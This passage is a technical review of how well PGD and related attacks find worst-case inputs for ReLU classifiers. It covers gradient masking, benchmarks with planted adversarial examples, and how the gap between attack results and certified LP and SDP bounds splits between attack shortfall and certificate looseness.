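The exact value is now 3, at the same corner, but nearly every run follows the gradient to the opposite corner and returns 2. The attack looks finished there because its value has levelled off, the restarts agree and the first-order gap is zero.

These two functions prove that no limit on size, however strict, guarantees that PGD finds M. They are artificial, though, and don't show how often training produces networks like them.

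### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has no useful gradients for an attack to follow. Flat regions of the loss, a saturated loss, gradients that lead to a local maximum below the global one, and erratic gradients can all cause it.

Masked gradients have misled researchers on networks of all sizes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. The designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but did not prove it with certificates. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

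One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the output but replaced the jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

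Other defences added randomness, which Athalye and colleagues overcame by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One such defence had 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack and 0% under the attack that used averaged gradients.

Evaluation has become stricter since then. One of the nine defences was originally tested with a single gradient step, whereas researchers now commonly run AutoAttack alongside PGD. Athalye and colleagues also called for adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence after it is complete. Researchers still sometimes skip these. Zou and colleagues did, and they acknowledge that an attack designed for their networks might reveal further weaknesses.

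### Planted adversarial examples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to have adversarial examples that attacks miss. They did this to test verifiers, since a verifier that claims to prove a network robust in a region containing such an example must have a bug.

1. Draw random inputs, give each a random label of 0 or 1, and place a ball with ε = 0.2 or 0.5 around it.
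2. In half of the balls, choose a random point near a corner and assign it the wrong label.
3. Train the network to put the wrong class slightly ahead at each of these points, by about 0.01, and to classify correctly the points that PGD finds. This PGD attack uses up to 150 restarts of 150 steps.
4. Attack the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and with AutoAttack, and keep only the balls where both fail.

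The 26 networks misclassified all 260 planted points. PGD and AutoAttack together succeeded in only 54 (21%) of the 260 balls containing these points. On the four fully connected networks, which have ten inputs, they failed in 31 of 40 balls. Even a very thorough attack can therefore be unreliable on a network with few inputs. But these four networks have more than 3,000 hidden units, compared with 60 in Soletskyi and Dalrymple's ten-input network, so the result doesn't show that training could hide adversarial examples as well in a network with only 60 hidden units.

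The misses also don't show that PGD's values were far from M. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly classified point. A tiny shortfall may explain these misses, as it may for the images whose adversarial examples lie near the edge of the ball, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the margins PGD reached.

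Hiding the examples took special training. When the network trained only on the newest points PGD had found, none of the planted examples stayed hidden, so Zhou and colleagues kept the points from the last 300 passes through the data. Replacing the small target margin with ordinary cross-entropy also left few examples hidden, at most 1.2 out of ten on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the margin. This suggests that such examples rarely arise by accident, but the evidence is limited because an unplanted example that no attack found would have gone unnoticed.

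Complete verifiers also had trouble finding the planted examples within 100 seconds. Some versions of three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, incorrectly certified that some of the balls contained none. α,β-CROWN and a second verifier shared a faulty library, which its developers then fixed. An adversarial example can therefore exist even when an attack finds none and a verifier reports a proof that there are none. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition used a version of the benchmark.

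### Searching through ReLU patterns

An attack can also search through the on-off patterns of the ReLUs instead of following the gradient through the ball. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) optimised over the linear regions that these patterns define. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined such a search with PGD.

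Their method, BaB-Attack, first runs PGD and collects near misses, points where the true class is only just ahead. Two searches then run in parallel:

- **From the whole ball down.** The search fixes eight ReLUs at a time as on or off, which gives 256 smaller problems. α,β-CROWN computes a bound for each. The search drops the problems that provably contain no adversarial example and favours those whose bounds leave the most room for one.
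- **From a near miss outwards.** The search fixes the ReLUs on which the near misses agree and frees those on which they disagree. A MILP solver then looks for the best point.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight image classifiers with 10,000 test images each. They first ran AutoAttack and two PGD attacks, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. Images are "unsettled" below if all three attacks failed on them and α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness. The last column is calculated from the counts. Its lower figure applies if every unsettled image has an adversarial example, and its upper figure counts only the adversarial examples that BaB-Attack found.

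| Network | ε | Found by the three attacks | Unsettled | Found by BaB-Attack | Share the three attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 97.1–98.7% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 78.7–98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 91.7–99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 86.1–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 69.4–99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 77.7–99.4% |
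| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 1,071 | 0 | – | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 463 | 1 | – | 99.8–100% |

Even on MNIST A, the smallest network, with about 52,500 parameters, strong attacks missed at least 20 attackable images, although they found at least 97% of such images. Attacks also missed images on network F, which had ordinary training, so misses can occur without adversarial training or a deliberate attempt to hide examples. How often this happens is uncertain, because most of F's unsettled images have not been resolved.

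G and H were trained to be easy to certify. On G, the three attacks found an adversarial example for every image that had one. G appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network on which Tjeng and colleagues' PGD attack succeeded for only 82% to 85% of such images. If so, a stronger attack would have found adversarial examples for all the images their attack missed.

On MNIST B, BaB-Attack found 6 adversarial examples when it searched only from the whole ball, and 31 when Zhang and colleagues added the search from near misses. PGD had therefore often come close, but restarting it from the near misses didn't help. On images where every attack failed, BaB-Attack still reached smaller margins for the true class than PGD did, so PGD hadn't found the smallest margin there either.

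### Reinforcement learning and a failed attack

Zou and colleagues changed how the loss is computed for each training image. The network draws a class, half the time from its predicted probabilities and half the time uniformly at random. If the class is correct, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log pₜ, where pₜ is the predicted probability of the true class. Otherwise the loss is zero. With ten classes, the chance of a correct draw is 0.5pₜ + 0.05, so images with a low pₜ contribute to training less often. Training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

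On the resulting networks, successive gradients in a PGD run tended to point in somewhat opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 on ordinarily trained networks. The gradients were also smaller, but that alone doesn't shorten the steps, because the attack divides each gradient by its length. The reversals are a more likely reason for the attack's failure.

Zou and colleagues then used other attacks to check whether the networks were really more robust. The table gives accuracies for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning and "adv." for added adversarial training.

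| Attack | Ordinary | RL | Ordinary + adv. | RL + adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 PGD, ε = 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

Without adversarial training, the large advantage of RL appears only under ℓ2 PGD. Two other figures from the study show how badly that attack failed. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 16/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 3.48, so the ℓ2 ball of radius 3.5 contains the entire ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255. In the ℓ∞ ball, PGD lowered the RL network's accuracy to 4.18%. The true accuracy in the larger ℓ2 ball can't be higher than that, but ℓ2 PGD left it at 65.52%. (This assumes that both tests used the same trained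 copy of the network.)

Networks trained with both RL and adversarial training kept their advantage under Square Attack and against adversarial examples made on another network. Neither attack uses the attacked network's gradients, so this is better evidence of real robustness. But the reward may not have caused the improvement, because the RL networks also trained for 20 times as many passes.

### Checks that reveal a failing attack

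Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients works better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some inputs stay correctly classified even with no limit on the radius.

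Zou and colleagues' RL network shows at least two of these signs. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network fooled it far more often than PGD run directly on it did. Raising the ℓ2 radius from 0.5 to 2 lowered its accuracy only from 71.17% to 69.05%, while the ordinary network's fell from 53.86% to 17.59%.

Some checks can expose a bad search. If the best value keeps rising with more restarts, the search is not finished. For a classifier, switching between cross-entropy and the margin, or attacking each wrong class separately, can reveal a problem with the objective. No such check can prove that the attack has found M. On SoundnessBench, neither 1,000 restarts nor AutoAttack found the hidden counterexamples.

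The radius check also works for a single output. M can't fall as the ball grows, so if the PGD value falls, the attack on the larger ball must have failed. If the value stays the same, the attack may have failed or the function may be flat. In the one-ReLU example, doubling the radius to 2 raises a random start's chance of landing on the slope to about 0.6%, so an attack with 256 starts finds the slope with a probability of about 79%. It then climbs to the point where every input is 2, and clipping that point to the original ball gives the exact maximiser.

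Another option is to change only the gradient computation, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. They note that this can also help on networks that already have gradients. If inactive ReLUs get a small positive slope in that computation, every run in the one-ReLU example reaches the maximum. The original network must still compute the output at the final point.

One can also test an attack on a network with a known adversarial example. Zhou and colleagues credit Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) with planting examples for this purpose. Those examples were not meant to be hard for strong attacks to find, so an attack that misses them is probably too weak to trust on other networks.

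## What the gap to a certified upper bound shows

When the exact value M is out of reach, researchers often judge a certified upper bound B by its distance from the PGD value. This distance is the empirical gap, and it has two parts:

B − PGD value = (B − M) + (M − PGD value) = Δ + s

Δ is how far the certified bound lies above the true worst-case loss, and s is how far the loss found by the attack falls below it. Soletskyi and Dalrymple wanted to measure Δ but reported Δ + s, which they correctly describe as an upper limit on Δ.

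Neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the gap. If the gap is 0.01, the certified bound and the PGD value are both within 0.01 of M. A gap of 10 is much less informative, because the error could come from the bound, the attack, or both.

### A tight bound that looks loose

The 40-input worked example from the section on the algorithm outputs the sum over all inputs of relu(xᵢ) + 3·relu(−xᵢ − 0.6), with each xᵢ between −1 and 1. Its exact maximum is 48, and the best of 256 PGD runs reaches about 38.

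Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The first is at most 1 and the second at most 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the upper bound is 2.2 per input and 88 in total.

A linear program (LP) does better by using the straight line above each ReLU. For relu(xᵢ) this line is (xᵢ + 1)/2. The input of the other ReLU ranges from −1.6 to 0.4, so its line is 0.2(1 − xᵢ). Adding them with their weights gives

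(xᵢ + 1)/2 + 0.6(1 − xᵢ) = 1.1 − 0.1xᵢ

This is highest at xᵢ = −1, where it equals 1.2, so the LP bound is 40 × 1.2 = 48, which is exact. The LP bound is 10 above the PGD value because PGD falls short of the true maximum by 10, but someone who knows only the PGD value would think the bound is loose. The interval bound is 50 above the PGD value, of which 40 is looseness in the bound and 10 is PGD's shortfall.

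The example also shows that the gap can grow with network size while the LP bound stays exact. With 10 inputs, the exact value and the LP bound are both 12, and the best of 256 runs reaches about 11, so the gap is about 1. With 40 inputs, the gap is about 10. On a plot of the gap against network size, the LP bound would wrongly seem to get looser much faster than the network grows.

### Comparing two certified bounds

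Suppose two methods give bounds B₁ and B₂ for the same network, B₁ is the higher one, and we subtract the same PGD value from both. The difference between the gaps is

(Δ₁ + s) − (Δ₂ + s) = Δ₁ − Δ₂ = B₁ − B₂

The shortfall cancels, so a weak attack can't affect which bound looks better or by how much. Computing the difference between the bounds doesn't require running an attack.

The shortfall doesn't cancel in the ratio of the gaps. Adding the same amount to both loosenesses pulls their ratio towards 1, so the true ratio is at least as large as the observed one:

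(Δ₁ + s)/(Δ₂ + s) ≤ Δ₁/Δ₂

In the worked example the gaps are 50 and 10, a ratio of 5, but the loosenesses are 40 and 0.

The shortfall s also can't exceed the gap to the better upper bound. If the two gaps are 10 and 1, at least 9 of the 10 must be looseness in the worse bound. The smaller gap could still be all looseness or all shortfall.

These rules apply to two bounds on the same network. If we compare the same bound on two networks, the shortfall may not cancel, because it may differ between them.

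### Linear and semidefinite bounds

The LP bound and α-CROWN both relax each ReLU separately, using straight lines to bound its output. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each layer separately in this way can give a tighter bound than the best such LP, which also uses linear programs to find the range of every hidden unit's input.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed an SDP that links different ReLUs. (It is not the SDP from their earlier paper, which applied only to networks with one hidden layer.) It starts from the fact that z = relu(y) is equivalent to three conditions:

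z ≥ 0

z ≥ y

z(z − y) = 0

The SDP then replaces numbers with vectors and products with inner products, as in Awasthi and colleagues' attack. Each vector's component along a fixed direction represents the original number. For a single ReLU, z can then be as large as half the sum of y's length and y's component along that direction.

One of their examples, which shows the SDP's advantage over the LP, is relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The exact maximum is 2. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so the LP's upper lines add up to x₁ + 2 and its bound is 3. The LP doesn't include the constraint that x₁ − x₂ must be 0 when x₁ + x₂ is 2. In the SDP, x₁ and x₂ become vectors of length at most 1, and the squared lengths of their sum and difference add up to at most 4. The two lengths therefore add up to at most 2√2, and the SDP bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

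The LP bound is sometimes lower than the SDP bound. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the LP is tighter for a single ReLU. In the 40-input example, where no two inputs interact, the SDP conditions above give a bound of about 56, compared with 48 for the LP.

### Soletskyi and Dalrymple's gap experiments

Soletskyi and Dalrymple compared this kind of SDP bound with α-CROWN on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of radius 1 around the origin. They varied the number of inputs d and gave each hidden layer 3d units. For each setting they created ten networks and either trained them or left them at their random starting weights. They trained on the two concentric spheres for the ℓ2 ball and on the surfaces of two concentric boxes for the ℓ∞ ball, stopping at 95% accuracy, or earlier if accuracy no longer improved.

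They report the results as plots with logarithmic axes and describe four patterns:

- In almost all cases, α-CROWN's gap was about ten times the SDP gap.
- The gaps grew roughly like a power of the network's size.
- The SDP gap hardly grew with d on the ℓ2 ball, and grew more slowly than d on the ℓ∞ ball.
- Both gaps were much wider on trained networks than on random ones.

The comparison between the two methods holds even if PGD fell far short of the worst-case loss. The SDP bound is lower than α-CROWN's regardless of the attack's result, and where α-CROWN's observed gap is ten times the SDP gap, its true looseness is at least ten times that of the SDP bound. In those cases, PGD's shortfall is also at most a tenth of α-CROWN's gap, so at least 90% of that gap is looseness. A large increase in α-CROWN's gap with network size must therefore be mostly an increase in looseness.

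The SDP gap is harder to interpret, because nothing in the experiment limits how much of it comes from PGD falling short of the true maximum. Where the gap hardly grows, it gives a nearly constant upper limit on the SDP bound's looseness. Where it grows, PGD may be getting worse while the SDP bound stays equally good. The maximum is harder for PGD to find with more inputs, as the worked example shows, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple checked PGD against exact values only on small networks.

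The wider SDP gap after training has the same problem, and it also depends on the scale of the network's output. If all the weights in the last layer become ten times larger, so do M, both bounds and the shortfall, although neither the attack nor the certificate has got worse in relative terms. Training can increase weights a lot, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple saw very large weights in classifiers that had become perfect. Dividing each gap by the range of outputs on the data would have removed this effect. Comparing exact values before and after training, on networks small enough for a solver to find them, would have shown whether the SDP bound or PGD caused the rest of the widening.

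### How the bounds grow with the number of inputs

Soletskyi and Dalrymple also prove two results, neither involving PGD, about random networks. They let the number of inputs and the hidden width h grow together at a fixed ratio. Here O(·) means "grows at most this fast", and Ω(·) means "grows at least this fast".

| Bound | ℓ2 ball | ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|
| SDP, any fixed number of hidden layers | O(1 + ε) | O(ε√d) |
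| LP and α-CROWN, one hidden layer without biases | Ω(εd) | Ω(εd) |

The proof for the SDP multiplies the largest input length by the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector. These stretch factors approach constants as random networks grow. The longest input has length ε in the ℓ2 ball and ε√d in the ℓ∞ ball, which explains the difference between the two columns.

For the LP, the proof uses the centre of the ball, where every hidden unit's input is 0 and the network's true output is therefore 0. Each unit's input ranges from −r to r over the ball, so the upper line allows an output of r/2 at the centre. The LP therefore allows a solution in which every unit with a positive output weight outputs r/2 and the others output 0. In the ℓ∞ ball, r is about ε√d/2, and this solution's total is about ε√(dh)/16. With 40 inputs, 120 hidden units and ε = 1, the LP bound is at least about 4.3.

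These results prove, without running any attack, that the LP bound is loose on the ℓ∞ ball. M can't exceed the SDP bound, which grows no faster than √d, so if the LP bound grows at least as fast as d, the gap between it and M must grow with d. Raghunathan and colleagues had already proved a similar result for networks with m hidden units, hidden-layer weights of +1 or −1, and output weights of 1. For these networks, the LP bound is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m).

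The proof of the LP result is weaker for the ℓ2 ball because it uses only the fact that every coordinate lies between −ε and ε, which is true of the whole box around the ball. If a verifier instead computes each unit's range over the ball itself, r is ε times the Euclidean length of the unit's weights, or about 0.58ε, and the same argument gives growth of only √d. The LP still falls behind the SDP as d grows, but more slowly than the theorem states.

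The constants matter at the sizes researchers use. For one hidden layer with h = 3d on the ℓ∞ ball, the SDP bound is provably below about 0.91ε√d and the LP bound is provably above about 0.11εd. These limits cross at around d = 70 inputs, so below that size the theorems don't guarantee that the SDP bound is tighter. In the experiments, it was tighter at almost every size tested.

The theorems also make the slow growth of the SDP gap on random networks less surprising. On the ℓ2 ball, the SDP bound and the size of the output at the centre both stay below a constant, so even an attack that never left the centre would produce a gap that stays below a constant. On the ℓ∞ ball, the same attack would produce a gap that grows no faster than √d. The slow growth that Soletskyi and Dalrymple observed is therefore evidence about the size of the SDP bound, but not about how close either PGD or the bound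 came to M.

### Training against the SDP bound on the ℓ∞ ball

Soletskyi and Dalrymple used the SDP bound to train classifiers whose output provably never exceeds zero in the ball. On the ℓ2 ball, this worked with up to 40 inputs, at accuracies between 91% and 97%. On the ℓ∞ ball, accuracy fell from 98.6% with two inputs to 61.7% with five. Putting every point in the inner class would score 50%. They suspect the SDP bound is too imprecise on the ℓ∞ ball to guide training, citing the gap experiments and their theorem.

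The gap can't settle this, but a direct calculation supports them. Consider the function

f(x) = Σᵢ [relu(xᵢ − 1) + relu(−xᵢ − 1)]

The classifier is zero everywhere in the ball and at least 0.3 on the surface of the outer box, so it separates the two classes perfectly. It needs only 2d ReLUs, all inactive throughout the ball, and interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum of 0. The SDP in Soletskyi and Dalrymple's paper gives an upper bound of about 0.41 per input, or 2.07 with five inputs. PGD would return 0, so the entire gap here comes from looseness in the SDP bound. An SDP-based training method could never accept this classifier as it stands, although it is safe and perfectly accurate.

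The bound fails here because the printed SDP contains no ranges for the hidden units. If it also used the upper limit of 0 that interval arithmetic finds for each unit, it would be exact. Raghunathan and colleagues include ranges of this kind between layers and report that without them the SDP left more than 90% of images uncertified. Ranges probably help less in a ball that covers a whole class, because many units vary widely there. Still, this standard addition might well tighten the SDP bound and remove some of the gap in the experiments.

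The trained ℓ∞ networks had two to five inputs, so a solver could have found M for them. That would have shown how much of the lost accuracy came from a loose bound and how much from difficulties in training.

### Splitting the gap with exact answers

Researchers have published attack, certified and exact results for a few small networks, so we can calculate how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate. Weng and colleagues reported all three for minimum adversarial distortion on two MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. For a distance, the certificate gives the lower bound and the attack gives the upper bound. The table shows ℓ∞ distances averaged over 100 images, each with a randomly chosen target class.

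| Network | Best certified distance | Exact distance | Attack | Certificate's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 94% |
| 3 layers | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 77% |

The certificate caused most of the gap on both networks, but the attack's share rose from 6% to 23% in the network with one more layer. The attack was Carlini–Wagner, so these shares may differ for PGD.

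Tjeng and colleagues found the same pattern with their own exact solver. The best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the exact one, and the gap was larger on deeper networks. They took the certified values from Weng and colleagues, so their result confirms the exact distances but adds no new evidence about the certificates.

Salman and colleagues used PGD on larger networks. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible LP bound, mostly to find out whether earlier methods were loose because of shortcuts or because of the relaxation itself. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest distance at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained to be easy to certify, and 1.5 to 2 on all the CIFAR-10 networks. These figures are medians over only ten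 images per data set.

PGD's error is probably too small to explain most of the larger ratios. Marro and Lombardi found that PGD overestimated the exact distance by 11% on average for their MNIST networks. If PGD's overestimate were about the same here, the exact distances would be around 1.35 to 4.5 times the certified ones.

For robust error, what the gap shows depends strongly on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues used Kolter and Wong's certification method to train four MNIST networks, one for each radius, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The MILP solver finished on these networks, so the exact error is known. The last three columns are calculated from their figures, in percentage points of the test set. "Fast LP" is the quick approximation that Kolter and Wong's method uses.

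| ε | PGD error | Exact error | Best LP bound | PGD's shortfall | Looseness of best LP | Looseness of fast LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.06 | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.48 | 1.17 | 5.34 |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.56 | 0.32 | 7.00 |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.32 | 0.45 | 4.72 |

At ε = 0.2 and above, PGD's shortfall caused 68% to 89% of the gap to the best LP bound, and the certificate's looseness caused the rest. The shortfall also shrinks the ratio between the two LPs' gaps, because it is part of both. At ε = 0.3, the fast LP's gap measured from PGD is about 3.3 times the best LP's, but its looseness is about 22 times as large.

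By contrast, on an adversarially trained network of the same size, PGD found an error of 15.86% at ε = 0.1, and the best LP bound was 61.59%. The solver's upper limit of 34.37% proves that at least 27 of the 46 points in this gap came from looseness in the LP bound. On an ordinarily trained network at ε = 0.05, PGD found an error of 53.37% and the best LP bound was 97.95%, but the solver lowered the upper limit only to 94.04%. More than 40 points could therefore come from either looseness in the LP bound or PGD's shortfall.

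Salman and colleagues concluded that a "convex relaxation barrier" limits every method that relaxes one layer at a time. The result for the adversarially trained network supports this without relying on PGD, because the solver's certified upper bound is far below the best LP bound.

### How tighter certificates limit PGD's misses

Without an exact answer, a tighter certificate can still show whether a gap comes from the attack or from a looser certificate. Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 on 1,000 random images each. The table gives the errors PGD found and the share of images each method failed to certify.

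| Training | PGD | SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 9% | 18% | 100% |
| Minimising a bound based on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Minimising an LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |

With the LP alone, the adversarially trained network has a gap of 91 points. The SDP proves that the network's true error on these images is at most 18%, so at least 82 of those points are due to looseness in the LP. This LP used interval arithmetic to bound the hidden units, so the best LP might have done better. The LP comes close to the SDP only on the network trained to minimise an LP bound, where 20% of the hidden units switched for a typical image, compared with 75% on the network trained with a gradient-based bound.

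The nine-point gap between PGD and the SDP is still unexplained. Raghunathan and colleagues found that after the PGD attack, the true class led by an average of 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones. They suggest that a stronger attack might break some of the uncertified images. That's possible, but a loose certificate would produce the same pattern, because it also fails first on robust images with small margins.

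Some evidence suggests that attack settings mattered on the network trained with a gradient-based bound. Raghunathan and colleagues' attack found an error of 15% on it, while Tjeng and colleagues' PGD attack found only 11.51% on what appears to be the same 500-unit network. A random sample of 1,000 images would rarely be off by 3.5 points, so Raghunathan and colleagues' attack was probably stronger.

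The SDP's main drawback is its computing time. Raghunathan and colleagues needed around 25 minutes per image, because it optimises over a matrix with a row and a column for every input and hidden unit. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, reduce this time by limiting the number of entries in each vector in the SDP, and ten or fewer were enough in their experiments. The smaller problem isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a poor solution. But the solver also produces multipliers (weights on the constraints), and with a small correction these give a valid certificate even if the solution isn't optimal.

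Chiu and Zhang tested this on three of Salman and colleagues' networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They used ℓ2 balls and the first 1,000 images that each network classified correctly. The last column is calculated from their counts for the worst case, where every uncertified image on which PGD found no adversarial example does have one.

| Training | ℓ2 radius | PGD failed | Best LP certified | α,β-CROWN certified | Low-rank SDP certified | Attackable images PGD found, at least |
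|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 209 | 672 | 762 | 95% |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 614 | 25 | 399 | 569 | 90% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 11 | 248 | 411 | 90% |
| Certified | 1.0 | 755 | 411 | 641 | 730 | 91% |
| Certified | 1.5 | 505 | 23 | 316 | 391 | 81% |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 728 | 797 | 911 | 94% |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 37 | 124 | 381 | 83% |

On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, robust accuracy under PGD was 77.4%. The LP certified only 20.9%, α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% with a 300-second limit, and the low-rank SDP certified 76.2%. With the LP alone, PGD could have missed adversarial examples for up to 565 images. α,β-CROWN reduced that maximum to 102 and the low-rank SDP reduced it to 12, so at least 553 of those 565 images were robust.

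PGD therefore found at least 95% of the attackable images on this adversarially trained network, compared with 88% on the one that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly. This result covers a small network and an ℓ2 ball, and it counts images instead of comparing PGD values with M. Chiu and Zhang also plot the average margins for PGD and the certificates at many radii. Their bound stays close to the PGD value until the margin approaches zero, and the gap widens at larger radii.

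In the table, the remaining gap also grows with the radius, from 12 images to 60 on the adversarially trained network. Chiu and Zhang expect their certificate to loosen in large balls, because exact verification is NP-hard and their method runs in polynomial time. PGD may also get worse in large balls, as it did in several of the comparisons with exact answers. The counts don't show how much each effect contributes to the gap.

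Adding ranges for the hidden units also made a large difference here. On the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.7, the low-rank SDP certified 187 images without them and 381 with them. This is another reason to suspect that Soletskyi and Dalrymple's SDP bound, which doesn't use them, was looser than necessary.

Certificates have closed most of the gap on small MNIST networks at moderate radii, but larger networks can still have a substantial gap. In Ladner and colleagues' 2026 checks, α,β-CROWN left 14.33% of the test images undecided on one image classifier, even though that classifier was trained to be easy to certify.
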